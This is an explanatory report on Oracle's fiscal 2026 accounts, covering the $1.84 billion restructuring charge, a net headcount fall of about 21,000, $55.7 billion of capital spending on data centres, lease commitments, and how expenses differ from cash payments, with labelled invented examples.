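# Oracle's $1.84 billion restructuring charge and $55.7 billion of data-centre spending in fiscal 2026

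## The filing, the two figures and the accounting terms

Oracle is an American software and cloud-computing company based in Austin, Texas. Lawrence Ellison founded it in 1977, and it sells databases, business applications and, increasingly, computing power to companies and governments. In June 2026 Oracle published its results for fiscal 2026, which ran from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026. Restructuring and related costs, chiefly severance pay, rose to $1.84 billion from $374 million a year earlier. Capital spending, mostly on data centres, reached $55.7 billion. The workforce shrank by about 21,000 people over the same year, and many commentators concluded that Oracle was cutting staff to pay for buildings and chips. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what each figure counts.

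### From software licences to rented computing

Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the American securities regulator, divides the company into three businesses: cloud and software, hardware, and services such as consulting. Cloud and software brings in 87% of revenue and is shifting towards cloud. A customer who buys a software licence gets a lasting right to use an Oracle program, often on the customer's own machines, and nearly always pays a further fee for support. A cloud customer pays for a subscription, or for the amount of computing used, and the work runs on machines that Oracle manages. Cloud services made up 37% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2024, 43% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. Software revenue stayed between $24.5 billion and $24.7 billion over those three years, and licence sales fell by 9% in fiscal 2026.

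Oracle's cloud revenue has two parts. Cloud applications, which are finished programs for tasks such as accounting and personnel management, brought in $15.9 billion in fiscal 2026, up 11%. Cloud infrastructure, which is rented servers, storage and networking, overtook applications, growing 77% to $18.1 billion. This growth affects Oracle's finances because, unlike a seller of software licences, which can leave customers to find their own computers, a company that rents out computing must secure the building, servers and chips first and earns revenue only once customers can use them.

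AI companies account for much of the new demand. In its earnings release, Oracle (2026) attributed the large increases in its revenue and contracted future revenue to demand for AI training and inference. Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both need large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, along with a permitted site, fast networking and a reliable supply of electricity. Oracle warned its investors that power in particular is scarce worldwide. An AI developer that rents from Oracle gets all of this under contract and leaves most of the construction to others.

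Cyprus Mail (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that Oracle had signed very large data-centre deals with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to TechSpot (2026), a large part of Oracle's spending relates to Stargate, a data-centre programme whose partners include OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year* (2026) reported that Oracle had delivered 42% of the planned capacity at Stargate's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, by the time of the June results. Oracle's remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue not yet recognised, grew from $138 billion to $638 billion during fiscal 2026. Much of that sum depends on data centres that Oracle and its suppliers have yet to complete.

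### What Oracle disclosed, and when

American securities law requires listed companies to file quarterly reports on Form 10-Q and an annual report on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's explanatory page *Form 10-K* describes the annual report as a comprehensive overview of the business that includes audited financial statements. Oracle's auditor, Ernst & Young, gave its opinion on the financial statements and their notes, which contain both the $1.84 billion and the $55.7 billion. The opinion does not cover Oracle's own approximate count of its employees, which appears in the description of the business at the front of the report, though this is no reason to doubt the count.

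Oracle disclosed a restructuring plan of up to $2.1 billion in its quarterly report of March 2026. On 10 June it issued its earnings release, a summary of results that companies publish ahead of the full annual report. Oracle reported that its operations had produced $32.0 billion of cash over the year and that capital spending had exceeded this by $23.7 billion, which puts capital spending at $55.7 billion. It had earlier told investors to expect $50 billion. The Next Web's account of the results also gave the restructuring charge as $1.8 billion.

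Oracle then filed its Form 10-K on 22 June. It contained the new headcount and details of the restructuring plan, including the amounts charged to each business and the amounts still unpaid. By the next day, news outlets were reporting the job losses alongside the data-centre spending, which had been public for nearly two weeks.

### Expenses and payments

The $1.84 billion and the $55.7 billion come from two financial statements with different rules. An income statement starts with revenue for a period, such as a year, and subtracts expenses to arrive at profit or loss, as the SEC's *What is an income statement?* sets out. An expense counts in the period when the company incurs it, even if the company pays it earlier or later. A cash flow statement covers the same period but records cash when it comes in or goes out. The SEC's *What is a statement of cash flows?* describes its three parts: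 cash from operating the business, cash from buying and selling long-term assets and investments, and cash from lenders and shareholders.

A small invented firm shows the difference. Suppose that it sells $500,000 of services in a year, for which its customers pay at once, and that it pays out $400,000 for wages, rent and electricity. On the first day of the year it buys a server for $120,000 in cash and expects to use it for six years. In December it dismisses a worker and owes her $30,000 in severance. It pays her $20,000 before the year ends and the remaining $10,000 in January. Leaving tax aside, its two statements for the year look like this:

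| | Income statement | Cash flow statement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sales | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Wages, rent and electricity | −$400,000 | −$400,000 |
| Severance | −$30,000 | −$20,000 |
| Server | −$20,000 | −$120,000 |
| Result | $50,000 profit | $40,000 more paid out than taken in |

The whole severance bill counts as an expense in the year of the dismissal, although a third of it is still unpaid. The firm has already paid the full price of the server, but only a sixth of that price counts as an expense this year, because the firm will use the machine for five more years. This yearly share is called depreciation. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) explains depreciation as spreading an asset's cost over the periods in which the company uses the asset.

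The right-hand column also gives the figures for two further terms. Operating cash flow is the cash that the business produces before it buys long-lived assets, here $500,000 less $400,000 less $20,000, or $80,000. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, here $80,000 less $120,000, or minus $40,000. The firm has made a profit but still has to find $40,000 from its savings, a lender or its owners. Wages are deducted in calculating operating cash flow, so the firm will have more operating cash in each later year that it does without the dismissed worker. Any help a job cut gives in paying for a server comes from this extra cash, and the severance payment delays the benefit.

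Oracle's accounts have the same shape. In fiscal 2026 Oracle earned a net profit of $17.1 billion and had operating cash flow of $32.0 billion. It paid $55.7 billion for capital assets, which left free cash flow at minus $23.7 billion. (Free cash flow is not a measure that the accounting rules define. Companies calculate it themselves, and Oracle uses the formula above.)

The $1.84 billion is an expense, recorded on the income statement under "restructuring and other", and part of it was still unpaid at the end of the fiscal year. The $55.7 billion is a cash payment, recorded on the cash flow statement under investing activities. News reports often missed this difference. Cyprus Mail, for example, wrote that Oracle "spent" $1.84 billion on severance payments and other exit costs. Oracle paid $1.34 billion in cash under its restructuring plans during the year, and some of that settled costs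 from earlier plans.

It is possible to put staff cuts and capital assets on one scale by taking both amounts from the same statement:

| Fiscal 2026, billions of dollars | Expense for the year | Cash paid in the year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restructuring | 1.84 | 1.34 |
| Data centres and other long-lived assets | 7.62 (depreciation) | 55.66 |

The assets cost about four times as much as the restructuring when measured as expenses, and more than forty times as much when measured in cash. Most reports invited a comparison of $55.7 billion with $1.84 billion, a ratio of about thirty, which mixes a cash figure with an expense. The table's depreciation figure includes equipment that Oracle bought in earlier years and excludes much of what it bought in fiscal 2026, which was not yet in service. Both measures also count severance, which is the cost of ending jobs, and leave out the saving that commentators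 had in mind, which is the pay Oracle no longer owes afterwards.

### The headcount

Oracle had about 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026, with about 49,000 in the United States and 92,000 elsewhere. Research and development was the largest group, with 43,000. The total had been about 162,000 a year earlier, so the workforce fell by about 21,000, or 13%.

The fall of 21,000 is a net change: the number of people who resigned, retired or lost a job, minus the number hired. The number of dismissals could therefore be higher or lower than 21,000. To take two invented examples, the workforce would shrink by 21,000 if Oracle dismissed 27,000 people, lost 8,000 more to resignation and retirement, and hired 14,000, or if it dismissed 15,000, lost 10,000 and hired 4,000. Some hiring probably did continue, since The Next Web's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* (2026) reported that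 some cloud-infrastructure and AI teams had grown. That article correctly called the 21,000 a net reduction in its text, but Moon (2026) treated the entire fall as layoffs in her headline, *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*.

The larger figure of 30,000 began as a forecast. Before the main round of layoffs, analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, estimated that Oracle would cut between 20,000 and 30,000 jobs. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Could Axe 30,000 Jobs as AI Data Centre Costs Surge* (2026) put this at roughly 12% to 18% of staff. On 31 March, employees in several countries received emails ending their employment. The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026) used the upper end of the estimate in its headline, although the article added that Oracle had not confirmed a total. By June, the same outlet was reporting as fact that Oracle "cut up to 30,000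 employees", without citing a new count.

The figures of 21,000 and 30,000 are compatible because they refer to different things. TD Cowen predicted how many people Oracle would dismiss, while 21,000 is the net fall in Oracle's own count of its employees. Each new recruit makes the net fall smaller without changing the number of people dismissed. Timing may also matter, because anyone still working out a notice period on 31 May would presumably have counted as an employee. A net fall of 21,000 is compatible with many different numbers of dismissals, so it gives little support to the lower end of TD Cowen's range, even though the two are close. The 21,000 figure is the one to use for the change in the size of the workforce, and TD Cowen's range should be quoted as an outside estimate of dismissals.

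Commentators claim that Oracle cut these jobs, at least in part, to free money for its data centres. The Next Web called the job cuts and the spending a "trade-off" and wrote that Oracle was "not alone in converting payroll into data centre spending".

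## What the $1.84 billion restructuring charge contains

Oracle records the cost of its job cuts in an income statement line called "restructuring and other", which came to $1,838 million in fiscal 2026. According to Note 7 to its financial statements, most of this is restructuring expense, which covers severance pay, the cost of ending contracts and certain other exit costs. The rest is a small net amount of other operating expenses.

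| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restructuring | 404 | 299 | 1,779 |
| Other, net | 314 | 75 | 59 |
| Total | 718 | 374 | 1,838 |

The smaller item probably has little to do with job cuts. In its quarterly report for the period to November 2025, Oracle still listed restructuring separately from "acquisition related and other" expenses, and it seems to have merged the two lines for the annual report. In fiscal 2026, restructuring alone was six times its fiscal 2025 level and more than four times its fiscal 2024 level. The combined line was almost five times its 2025 level but only about two and a half times its 2024 level, because other items were unusually large in 2024.

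Press accounts did not distinguish between these items. Jungco (2026), in *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI*, citing Reuters, wrote that Oracle had spent $1.84 billion on severance payments and other exit costs. GDN Online's *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption* (2026) used almost the same words and gave $374 million as the amount spent a year earlier. Both totals include the other items and measure expenses rather than cash payments. Oracle paid $1,341 million in cash under its restructuring plans in fiscal 2026 and $328 million in fiscal 2025. Severance is only part of the $1.84 billion, though very likely most of it, since Oracle describes the restructuring costs of its three businesses as primarily severance. Note 7 does not give a separate figure for it.

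### The 2026 Restructuring Plan by business

Large companies usually group job cuts and other exits into plans. Management approves each plan, estimates its costs and tracks them until the work is finished. Oracle began its 2026 Restructuring Plan between June and August 2025 and recorded $1,804 million of expense for it in fiscal 2026. Restructuring expense for the whole company was lower, at $1,779 million, because Oracle reduced its estimates for older plans by $25 million and deducted that amount from the total.

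The plan is much larger than the one before it. Oracle recorded $746 million under its 2024 Restructuring Plan over two years, well under half of what it recorded under the 2026 plan in one. Note 7 gives these figures for the 2026 plan at the end of the fiscal year:

| Millions of dollars | Initial costs | Adjustments | Paid in cash | Still owed | Expected total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloud and software | 601 | 58 | 439 | 219 | 786 |
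| Hardware | 75 | 3 | 49 | 29 | 83 |
| Services | 290 | 17 | 157 | 149 | 399 |
| Other | 674 | 86 | 591 | 170 | 835 |
| Whole plan | 1,640 | 164 | 1,236 | 567 | 2,103 |

The first two columns add up to the expense. The amount still owed is that expense minus the cash paid, apart from differences of $1 million due to exchange rates and other small items.

An adjustment is a change to an estimate that Oracle has already recorded. Suppose Oracle records $10 million for dismissals in one country, and talks with staff representatives then raise the cost to $11 million. The first $10 million is an initial cost and the extra $1 million is an adjustment. Adjustments added 10% to the initial costs of the 2026 plan. Under the 2024 plan, adjustments slightly reduced the costs, which means Oracle's first estimates for that plan were a little too high. Oracle does not explain the change in Note 7.

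The largest row is "other", with $760 million of expense, or 42% of the plan. It covers severance for employees outside Oracle's three businesses and certain other plan costs. Oracle leaves research and development and general administration out of those businesses' results, so the row probably includes severance for many software developers and for finance, legal and personnel staff. Cloud and software accounts for $659 million, or 37%. That business has its own sales and marketing costs, so its share presumably includes severance for sales staff.

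Services accounts for 17% of the plan's expense, although it brings in less than 9% of Oracle's revenue. Consulting depends heavily on people, so job cuts there require more severance per dollar of revenue. Hardware accounts for the remaining 4%.

The $659 million cloud and software row combines the licence business, where sales are falling, with the cloud infrastructure business that is filling the new data centres. The accounts do not show how much belongs to each, so the row does not show whether Oracle moved money from old products to data centres.

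By 31 May 2026 Oracle had paid about two-thirds of the plan's expense in cash. It had also paid $105 million of the $212 million it owed under earlier plans at the start of the year, which brings its payments under all plans to the $1,341 million given above. It ended the year owing $653 million, of which it classed $581 million as a current liability, generally meaning due within a year. A good part of the cash cost of the fiscal 2026 cuts therefore falls in fiscal 2027.

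### When a company can record severance

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, has two main standards for severance. They differ on when the expense begins.

Topic 420 of the board's rulebook covers one-off packages that a company designs for a particular round of cuts. The company can record the cost only after it has met several conditions:

- Managers with the authority to do so have committed the company to the plan.
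- The plan sets out how many people will go, their types of job, their locations and the expected completion date.
- The terms are detailed enough for employees to work out what they will receive.
- Significant changes to the plan are unlikely.
- The company has told the employees.

If employees must keep working beyond a minimum period to earn the payment, the company spreads the expense over the time they have left to work. The minimum is the legal notice period, or 60 days where the law sets none.

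Topic 712 covers severance that a company already owes under a contract or a standing policy. The company generally records the expense once payment is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount, which can happen before any employee has heard about the cuts. A multinational company may well use both standards, because severance terms differ between countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts*, noted that two-thirds of Oracle's staff work outside the United States, where the law sets the timetable for dismissals.

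As a result, Oracle may record the cost of a departure in a different quarter from the departure itself. An employee in one country may leave on the day the email arrives, while a colleague elsewhere stays on the payroll through a long consultation. Oracle might record the severance of both in the same quarter.

Neither standard lets a company record the whole cost of a plan just because management has approved it. In its first quarterly report on the 2026 plan, Oracle wrote that it would record the costs "as they are incurred". On 31 August 2025, it expected the plan to cost up to $1,614 million. It had recorded $415 million of this as an expense, of which it had paid $62 million and still owed $353 million. The other $1,199 million was a forecast, so it had not reduced Oracle's profit and was not a liability on the balance sheet.

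Oracle owed the $353 million to departing employees and other parties, and would pay it from its general funds when it fell due rather than from money set aside. A plan's estimated total is even less like a reserve, since most of it may relate to people the company has not yet dismissed.

### How the estimate grew from $1.6 billion to $2.8 billion

Oracle published the $1.6 billion estimate in September 2025 and repeated it in December. Fortune (2026) calculated in early March that Oracle still had about $788 million of it to record. Later that month Oracle raised the estimate by about $500 million. CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026) cites the quarterly report for both the new total and the expense for the three months to February. In September 2026 Oracle raised the estimate again, to about $2.8 billion.

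| Quarter | Expense recorded, $ million | Running total, $ million | Latest estimate for the plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June to August 2025 | 415 | 415 | $1.6 billion |
| September to November 2025 | 411 | 826 | $1.6 billion |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 156 | 982 | $2.1 billion |
| March to May 2026 | 822 | 1,804 | $2.1 billion |
| June to August 2026 | about 300 | about 2,100 | $2.8 billion |

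The $822 million is the full-year expense minus the expense for the first nine months. The last row is based on Moneycontrol Hindi's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026), which put the costs Oracle had already incurred at about $2.1 billion. Subtracting the $1,804 million recorded by May leaves roughly $300 million for the summer.

Oracle recorded the $1.84 billion expense for fiscal 2026 in two periods, in almost equal amounts. The first, from June to November 2025, accounts for 46% of the total and came before Oracle enlarged the restructuring plan. The second, from March to May 2026, includes the well-known layoffs of 31 March.

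Oracle paid these costs more slowly than it recorded them. It had paid 15% of the plan's recorded costs by the end of August 2025 and 55% by the end of November. It paid another $781 million between December and May.

The charge also lowers Oracle's profit under standard accounting rules, but not on the company's own adjusted measure, which leaves out restructuring and items such as pay in shares. In its June release, Oracle reported fourth-quarter operating income of $6.1 billion under the standard rules and $8.6 billion on the adjusted measure. It attributed the growth of the adjusted figure partly to "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter". If those actions include job cuts, as seems likely, the adjusted measure includes the benefit of the cuts but not the severance.

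The changes by business show where the plan grew. Between November 2025 and May 2026 the expected total rose by $489 million:

| Millions of dollars | Expected in November 2025 | Expected in May 2026 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloud and software | 484 | 786 | 302 |
| Hardware | 67 | 83 | 16 |
| Services | 326 | 399 | 73 |
| Other | 737 | 835 | 98 |

Cloud and software accounted for 62% of the increase. Oracle's original plan had put the largest expected cost in the "other" row, outside the three businesses, so the increase shifted the plan's expected costs towards cloud and software, which earns most of Oracle's revenue.

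News reports often made Oracle's forecasts of restructuring costs sound firmer than they were. After the September increase, Stanciuc's headline said Oracle was setting aside $700 million more, and the summary of Free Press Journal's *Oracle To Spend $700 Million To Expand Job Cuts* described the $2.8 billion as restructuring expenses that Oracle had disclosed. CRN had written in March that Oracle had "allocated" the original $1.6 billion. Stanciuc had more reason to connect the $700 million with cuts still to come. If Oracle had recorded about $2.1 billion by the end of August, it had used up almost all of the previous estimate, and the remaining $700 million was for costs not yet incurred.

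The estimates are still useful as a warning of layoffs. Oracle raised the total in March 2026 about three weeks before a large round, and in September days before another. An increase suggests that management has approved more cuts or expects the existing ones to cost more, but readers can't tell from it how many people will lose their jobs.

### The rounds of layoffs

The first cuts of the period came in August and September 2025. Millward (2026), in *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, listed layoffs in the summer of 2025 and in March 2026 as the rounds before the latest one. Oracle recorded $826 million under the plan in the six months around the 2025 cuts, slightly more than in the quarter that contained the March round. If the cost per dismissal was similar, the 2025 cuts were roughly as large in total as the March round, though they received much less attention.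 That assumption is very uncertain, because the mix of countries and seniority may have differed.

In early March 2026, Fortune cited a Bloomberg report that Oracle was considering thousands of layoffs. The layoff emails of 31 March reached employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and Uruguay, according to *Oracle закладывает дальнейший рост расходов на реструктуризацию* (2026), an article from the Russian computing publisher Открытые системы. Oracle did not confirm the total number of layoffs.

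Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* describes an August report of further job cuts, with some teams facing losses of 10% or more. That percentage cannot be applied to the whole company, because such reports tend to focus on the teams that will lose most.

The next round followed in mid-September. Tech Times UK's *Oracle's Cold 6 AM Layoff Emails Hit Staff* (2026) described early-morning emails telling employees that it was their last working day. Открытые системы reported that Oracle attributed each job loss in the notices to a review of its business needs and to wider organisational changes, and had used similar wording in March. The same article cited an internal document under which dismissal terms varied.

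Oracle did not disclose how many people it dismissed in September. Millward looked for patterns in dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who identified themselves as former employees. The posts came from engineering, customer support and other functions, and from several product divisions, including NetSuite, which sells business software to smaller companies; Cerner, a medical-records business that Oracle bought in 2022; and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. Such posts can show that a division lost staff, but they can't be used to estimate the total number dismissed, because people who post about losing a job are not a random sample. Employees in some countries or occupations may be much less likely to post.

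The cuts affected older products and also Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the business for which Oracle is building data centres. *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026) reported that Oracle was still hiring for AI and data-centre roles.

Business Standard's *Oracle begins fresh layoffs as AI infrastructure spending keeps rising* (2026) placed the new round after the fall in headcount of 21,000 in fiscal 2026. That figure covers the year to 31 May, so it excludes the people Oracle dismissed in September. The $1.84 billion also excludes their severance, unless Oracle had already judged those payments probable by May. Most of the cost should appear in the accounts for June to November 2026. Oracle published its report for the equivalent autumn quarter of 2025 in December.

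### Why $86,000 per job is not the average severance

The plan's $1,804 million of expense and the 21,000 fall in headcount do not cover the same group of people. Dividing the expense by the fall in headcount gives about $86,000, but this is not the average payment to a dismissed employee.

The 21,000 is a net change, so the number of dismissals could be higher or lower. The same expense would average about $67,000 per dismissal if there were 27,000 dismissals, the invented figure used earlier, and about $120,000 if there were 15,000.

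Timing causes a second mismatch. The expense could include severance for people who were working out their notice on 31 May and so remained in the headcount. Others may have left in June 2025 with severance that Oracle had already recorded in fiscal 2025. Oracle began fiscal 2026 still owing $171 million under its 2024 plan.

The expense also includes some contract termination and other exit costs, so the true average severance would be lower than the calculation suggests. Even an average based on exact dismissal and severance figures would hide wide differences, because a long-serving engineer in California and a recent recruit in India would have different salaries and legal rights.

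The $86,000 figure is best treated as the plan's cost divided by the change in Oracle's headcount. It can help compare the cost of the cuts with the pay Oracle no longer owes, if the comparison allows for the same uncertainty about how many people Oracle dismissed. It is almost no guide to what a departing employee can expect.

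## What the $55.7 billion of capital spending covers and leaves out

Oracle's capital expenditure grew eightfold in two years, while its revenue grew by about a quarter. Oracle's accounts give these figures:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital expenditure | $6.9 billion | $21.2 billion | $55.7 billion |
| As a share of revenue | 13% | 37% | 83% |
| Depreciation | $3.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $7.6 billion |

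The $55.7 billion is Oracle's entire capital expenditure, so it includes any spending on offices, furniture and computers for Oracle's own staff. *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026) treated all of it as data-centre spending. Oracle does not break down the total by purpose, but it attributes the $34.4 billion increase in fiscal 2026 mainly to expanding its data centres.

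"Data-centre spending" is a fair description of the $55.7 billion, as long as readers do not take it to mean mainly buildings. Oracle's capital expenditure for all purposes was $6.9 billion in fiscal 2024. If it had spent that much on things other than data centres in fiscal 2026, data centres would still account for roughly 88% of the total. The real share is probably higher, because some of the 2024 money also went on data centres.

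### Mostly equipment

Note 4 to the accounts lists what Oracle owns by type, at original cost:

| Millions of dollars | Useful life | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computers, networks and machinery | 1–6 years | 30,345 | 59,634 | +29,289 |
| Buildings and improvements | 1–40 years | 10,881 | 21,263 | +10,382 |
| Furniture, fixtures and other | 5–15 years | 466 | 452 | −14 |
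| Land | none | 1,352 | 1,329 | −23 |
| Construction in progress | none yet | 16,510 | 39,973 | +23,463 |
| Total | | 59,554 | 122,651 | +63,097 |

The first row consists mainly of servers and networking equipment, which Oracle depreciates over six years. "Construction in progress" is mostly servers, networking equipment and leasehold improvements (alterations a tenant makes to a rented building) that Oracle has not yet put to use in its data centres. These two rows account for 84% of the increase.

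Oracle's land holdings shrank slightly during the largest building programme in its history because it rents much of its data-centre space. Landlords pay for the site and the structure, and Oracle pays for the equipment. The new leases run for fifteen years or more, but the servers have a six-year life, so Oracle will have to replace the equipment at least twice before such a lease ends or find another use for the space.

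The total in the table rose by $7.4 billion more than Oracle paid in capital expenditure. Nearly all of the gap comes from $4.9 billion of assets that Oracle took on under finance leases and a $2.3 billion rise in its unpaid bills for capital assets. Accounting rules treat finance leases much like purchases, although Oracle pays for the assets over many years.

### How the forecast rose from $35 billion

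In September 2025 Oracle expected capital spending of about $35 billion in fiscal 2026. (AllMind AI, an investment-news service, mistook this total for the size of the increase.) In December Oracle raised the forecast to $50 billion. TechRadar, a technology site, reported both the new forecast and a jump in Oracle's lease commitments. The forecast was still $50 billion when Fortune (2026) covered Oracle's results in March. Oracle ended up spending $55.7 billion, which was 59% more than the September forecast and 11% more than the December one.

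Oracle had spent $39.2 billion by the end of February, which left $10.8 billion for the final quarter if it was to meet its last forecast. It spent $16.5 billion. Customers paid Oracle $4.6 billion in advance under large contracts that quarter, and the extra spending may have been largely on equipment covered by those payments. If so, Oracle used less of its own money on the overshoot than the full $5.7 billion.

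### The contracts behind the building

Oracle was building to fulfil contracts it had already signed. It reported with its first-quarter results that its remaining performance obligations, or contracted future revenue, had risen from $138 billion in May 2025 to $455 billion by the end of August. The total was $553 billion in February 2026 and $638 billion in May, so almost two-thirds of the year's increase came in the first three months.

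Little of this money arrives soon. Oracle expects to recognise the $638 billion on this timetable:

| Period | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---:|---:|
| June 2026 to May 2027 | 12% | $77 billion |
| June 2027 to May 2029 | 34% | $217 billion |
| June 2029 to May 2031 | 34% | $217 billion |
| After May 2031 | 20% | $128 billion |

The $77 billion covers every Oracle business, including software support and cloud applications, so AI computing is only part of it. Revenue from the large AI contracts can't start until the data centres are ready.

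Some contracts turn into revenue faster than others. On the December 2025 earnings call, transcribed in AllMind AI's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, Oracle's management said most of the latest quarter's new contracts could use capacity available in the near term, and it expected these contracts to add $4 billion of revenue.

OpenAI is the best-known customer. In June 2026, Oracle had yet to deliver more than half of the planned capacity at Abilene, the main Stargate site, and the undelivered capacity could not yet earn revenue. Other sites are further behind. eWeek's *Oracle Lease Commitments Surge Nearly 150% Amid AI Infrastructure Expansion* reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some OpenAI data centres from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. Such delays postpone revenue, while Oracle may already have paid for some of the equipment.

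The accounts do not show how much of the $638 billion OpenAI owes. No customer accounted for 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI contributed less than $6.7 billion that year. Its share of future revenue could be far larger, since Oracle attributes most of the growth in its obligations to customers to a few very large cloud contracts. Oracle warns investors that the return on its data centres depends on its key customers' ability to meet their obligations. Signed contracts are good evidence of demand, but the customers must still be able to pay over the next five or ten years.

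Oracle tells investors that it can adjust the timing of discretionary capital spending according to its cash position and access to financing, but it does not disclose how much of the planned spending is discretionary.

### Commitments and equipment outside the $55.7 billion

Because capital expenditure counts only cash paid for assets during the year, several large costs of the same data centres fall outside it:

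| At 31 May 2026 | Amount | Where the cost appears |
|---|---:|---|
| Capital assets not yet paid for | $5.3 billion | Later capital expenditure |
| Leases that have not begun | $260 billion | Mainly rent, over 15 to 19 years |
| Purchase obligations, mainly for power | $13.3 billion | Mainly running costs |
| Chips that customers supply | Part of $75 billion | The customers' own accounts |

Adding these amounts to the $55.7 billion would be a mistake because they fall due over very different periods, and part of the $75 billion concerns chips that Oracle buys itself.

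Assets that Oracle had bought but not yet paid for make the smallest difference. It owed $3.0 billion for them at the start of the year, which it presumably paid during the year, and $5.3 billion at the end. Counting purchases when Oracle made them, rather than when it paid for them, would raise the fiscal 2026 figure to about $58 billion.

The leases are by far the largest item. Oracle's commitments to leases that had not yet begun rose from roughly $100 billion in August 2025 to $248 billion in November. Bryant (2025) pointed out in *Oracle’s $248 Billion Rent is Next AI ‘Bombshell'* that the November figure appeared only in the full quarterly report, a day after the earnings release and analyst call. By May 2026 the total was $260 billion, substantially all of it for data centres.

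These commitments are off the balance sheet because accounting rules recognise a lease only when it begins, on the day the landlord hands over the facility. The tenant then records the present value of the future rent as a liability. Oracle's liabilities for leases already under way more than doubled during fiscal 2026, from $16.4 billion to $37.9 billion. Oracle discloses the $260 billion in Note 9 to its accounts, but a calculation of its debts that uses only the balance sheet will omit it.

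Spread evenly over fifteen to nineteen years, $260 billion is between $14 billion and $17 billion a year. Oracle's operating leases, the ordinary kind of rental, cost it $2.8 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle expects the new leases to begin at various dates up to fiscal 2029, so the full increase will take time to arrive. For one of them, Oracle has also guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of the landlord's borrowing, which adds to its risk.

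Most of this rent will probably never count as capital expenditure. Payments on an operating lease come out of operating cash flow, as do wages and electricity bills. Data centres will therefore leave Oracle with less cash for staff in two ways. Oracle will buy equipment with the cash its operations produce, and rent and power will reduce how much cash they produce. The $55.7 billion excludes rent and power, so it shows only part of the trade-off between data centres and staff.

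The purchase obligations of $13.3 billion are mainly for data-centre power. Only $1.8 billion falls due in fiscal 2027, and more than half of the total falls due after fiscal 2031. Shortly after fiscal 2026 ended, Oracle signed a further $19 billion of commitments to buy cloud infrastructure assets, which run for five years from fiscal 2027. Much of the $19 billion may appear as capital expenditure in later years because it is for assets.

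Customers also supply some of the chips. In its June earnings release, Oracle (2026) said that under some recent AI contracts the customer pays in advance and Oracle buys the GPUs, while under others the customer buys the GPUs and has Oracle install and run them. The hardware under both arrangements came to $75 billion, and Oracle did not give separate amounts. Only the GPUs that Oracle buys count towards its capital expenditure, even though the customer has provided the money. Oracle's management also told investors in December that suppliers might lease chips to Oracle instead of selling them, in which case the cost would appear as lease payments.

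As a result, capital expenditure is an imperfect guide to how much computing power Oracle is adding. Two identical halls of GPUs could differ by billions of dollars in Oracle's accounts, depending on who bought the chips. This also makes it harder to compare Oracle's spending with that of other cloud companies if their customers do not bring their own hardware.

### How the spending reaches the income statement

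Oracle's depreciation nearly doubled in fiscal 2026, from $3.9 billion to $7.6 billion, but it was less than a seventh of the year's capital expenditure. Oracle spreads the cost of a server over six years, and depreciation does not start until the server is ready for use.

Suppose Oracle pays $600 million for servers on 1 December 2025 and they enter service on 1 March 2026. Oracle counts the full $600 million as capital expenditure in fiscal 2026. For the first three months, it records the servers as construction in progress and doesn't depreciate them. It then depreciates them by $100 million a year, of which $25 million falls in the three months before the fiscal year ends on 31 May.

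| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | Each year, fiscal 2027 to 2031 | Fiscal 2032 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital expenditure | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Depreciation | 25 | 100 | 75 |

Only 4% of the servers' cost reduces profit in the year of purchase. If the building for them had still been unfinished on 31 May, none of the cost would have reduced that year's profit.

Oracle had $40 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of fiscal 2026. If they all had a six-year life, they would add about $6.7 billion to annual depreciation once in service, almost as much as Oracle's total depreciation for fiscal 2026. The increase will be somewhat smaller because the $40 billion includes building improvements, some of which last longer than six years.

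Depreciation has already risen, to $3.2 billion between June and August 2026 from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. At that rate it would total $12.6 billion over four quarters, even if Oracle put no more equipment into service.

Most of this expense presumably falls on the cloud and software business, where infrastructure costs rose by $5.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle's net profit for the year therefore reflects only a small part of what it spent on building that year. Oracle expects the same equipment to generate revenue as it depreciates in later years. If a major customer failed to pay, Oracle might have to write down the assets, recording years of expense in a single year.

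### Fiscal 2027: the $70 billion and $95 billion forecasts

Spending rose again after the annual report. In its September results, Oracle (2026) reported capital expenditure of $28.5 billion for June to August 2026, more than in the whole of fiscal 2025. Oracle also publishes a smaller figure called net cash outlay, which subtracts customer prepayments and adjusts for short-term financing linked to equipment purchases.

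| Billions of dollars | Capital expenditure | Net cash outlay | Cloud infrastructure revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June to August 2025 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| September to November 2025 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 4.1 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 4.9 |
| March to May 2026 | 16.5 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
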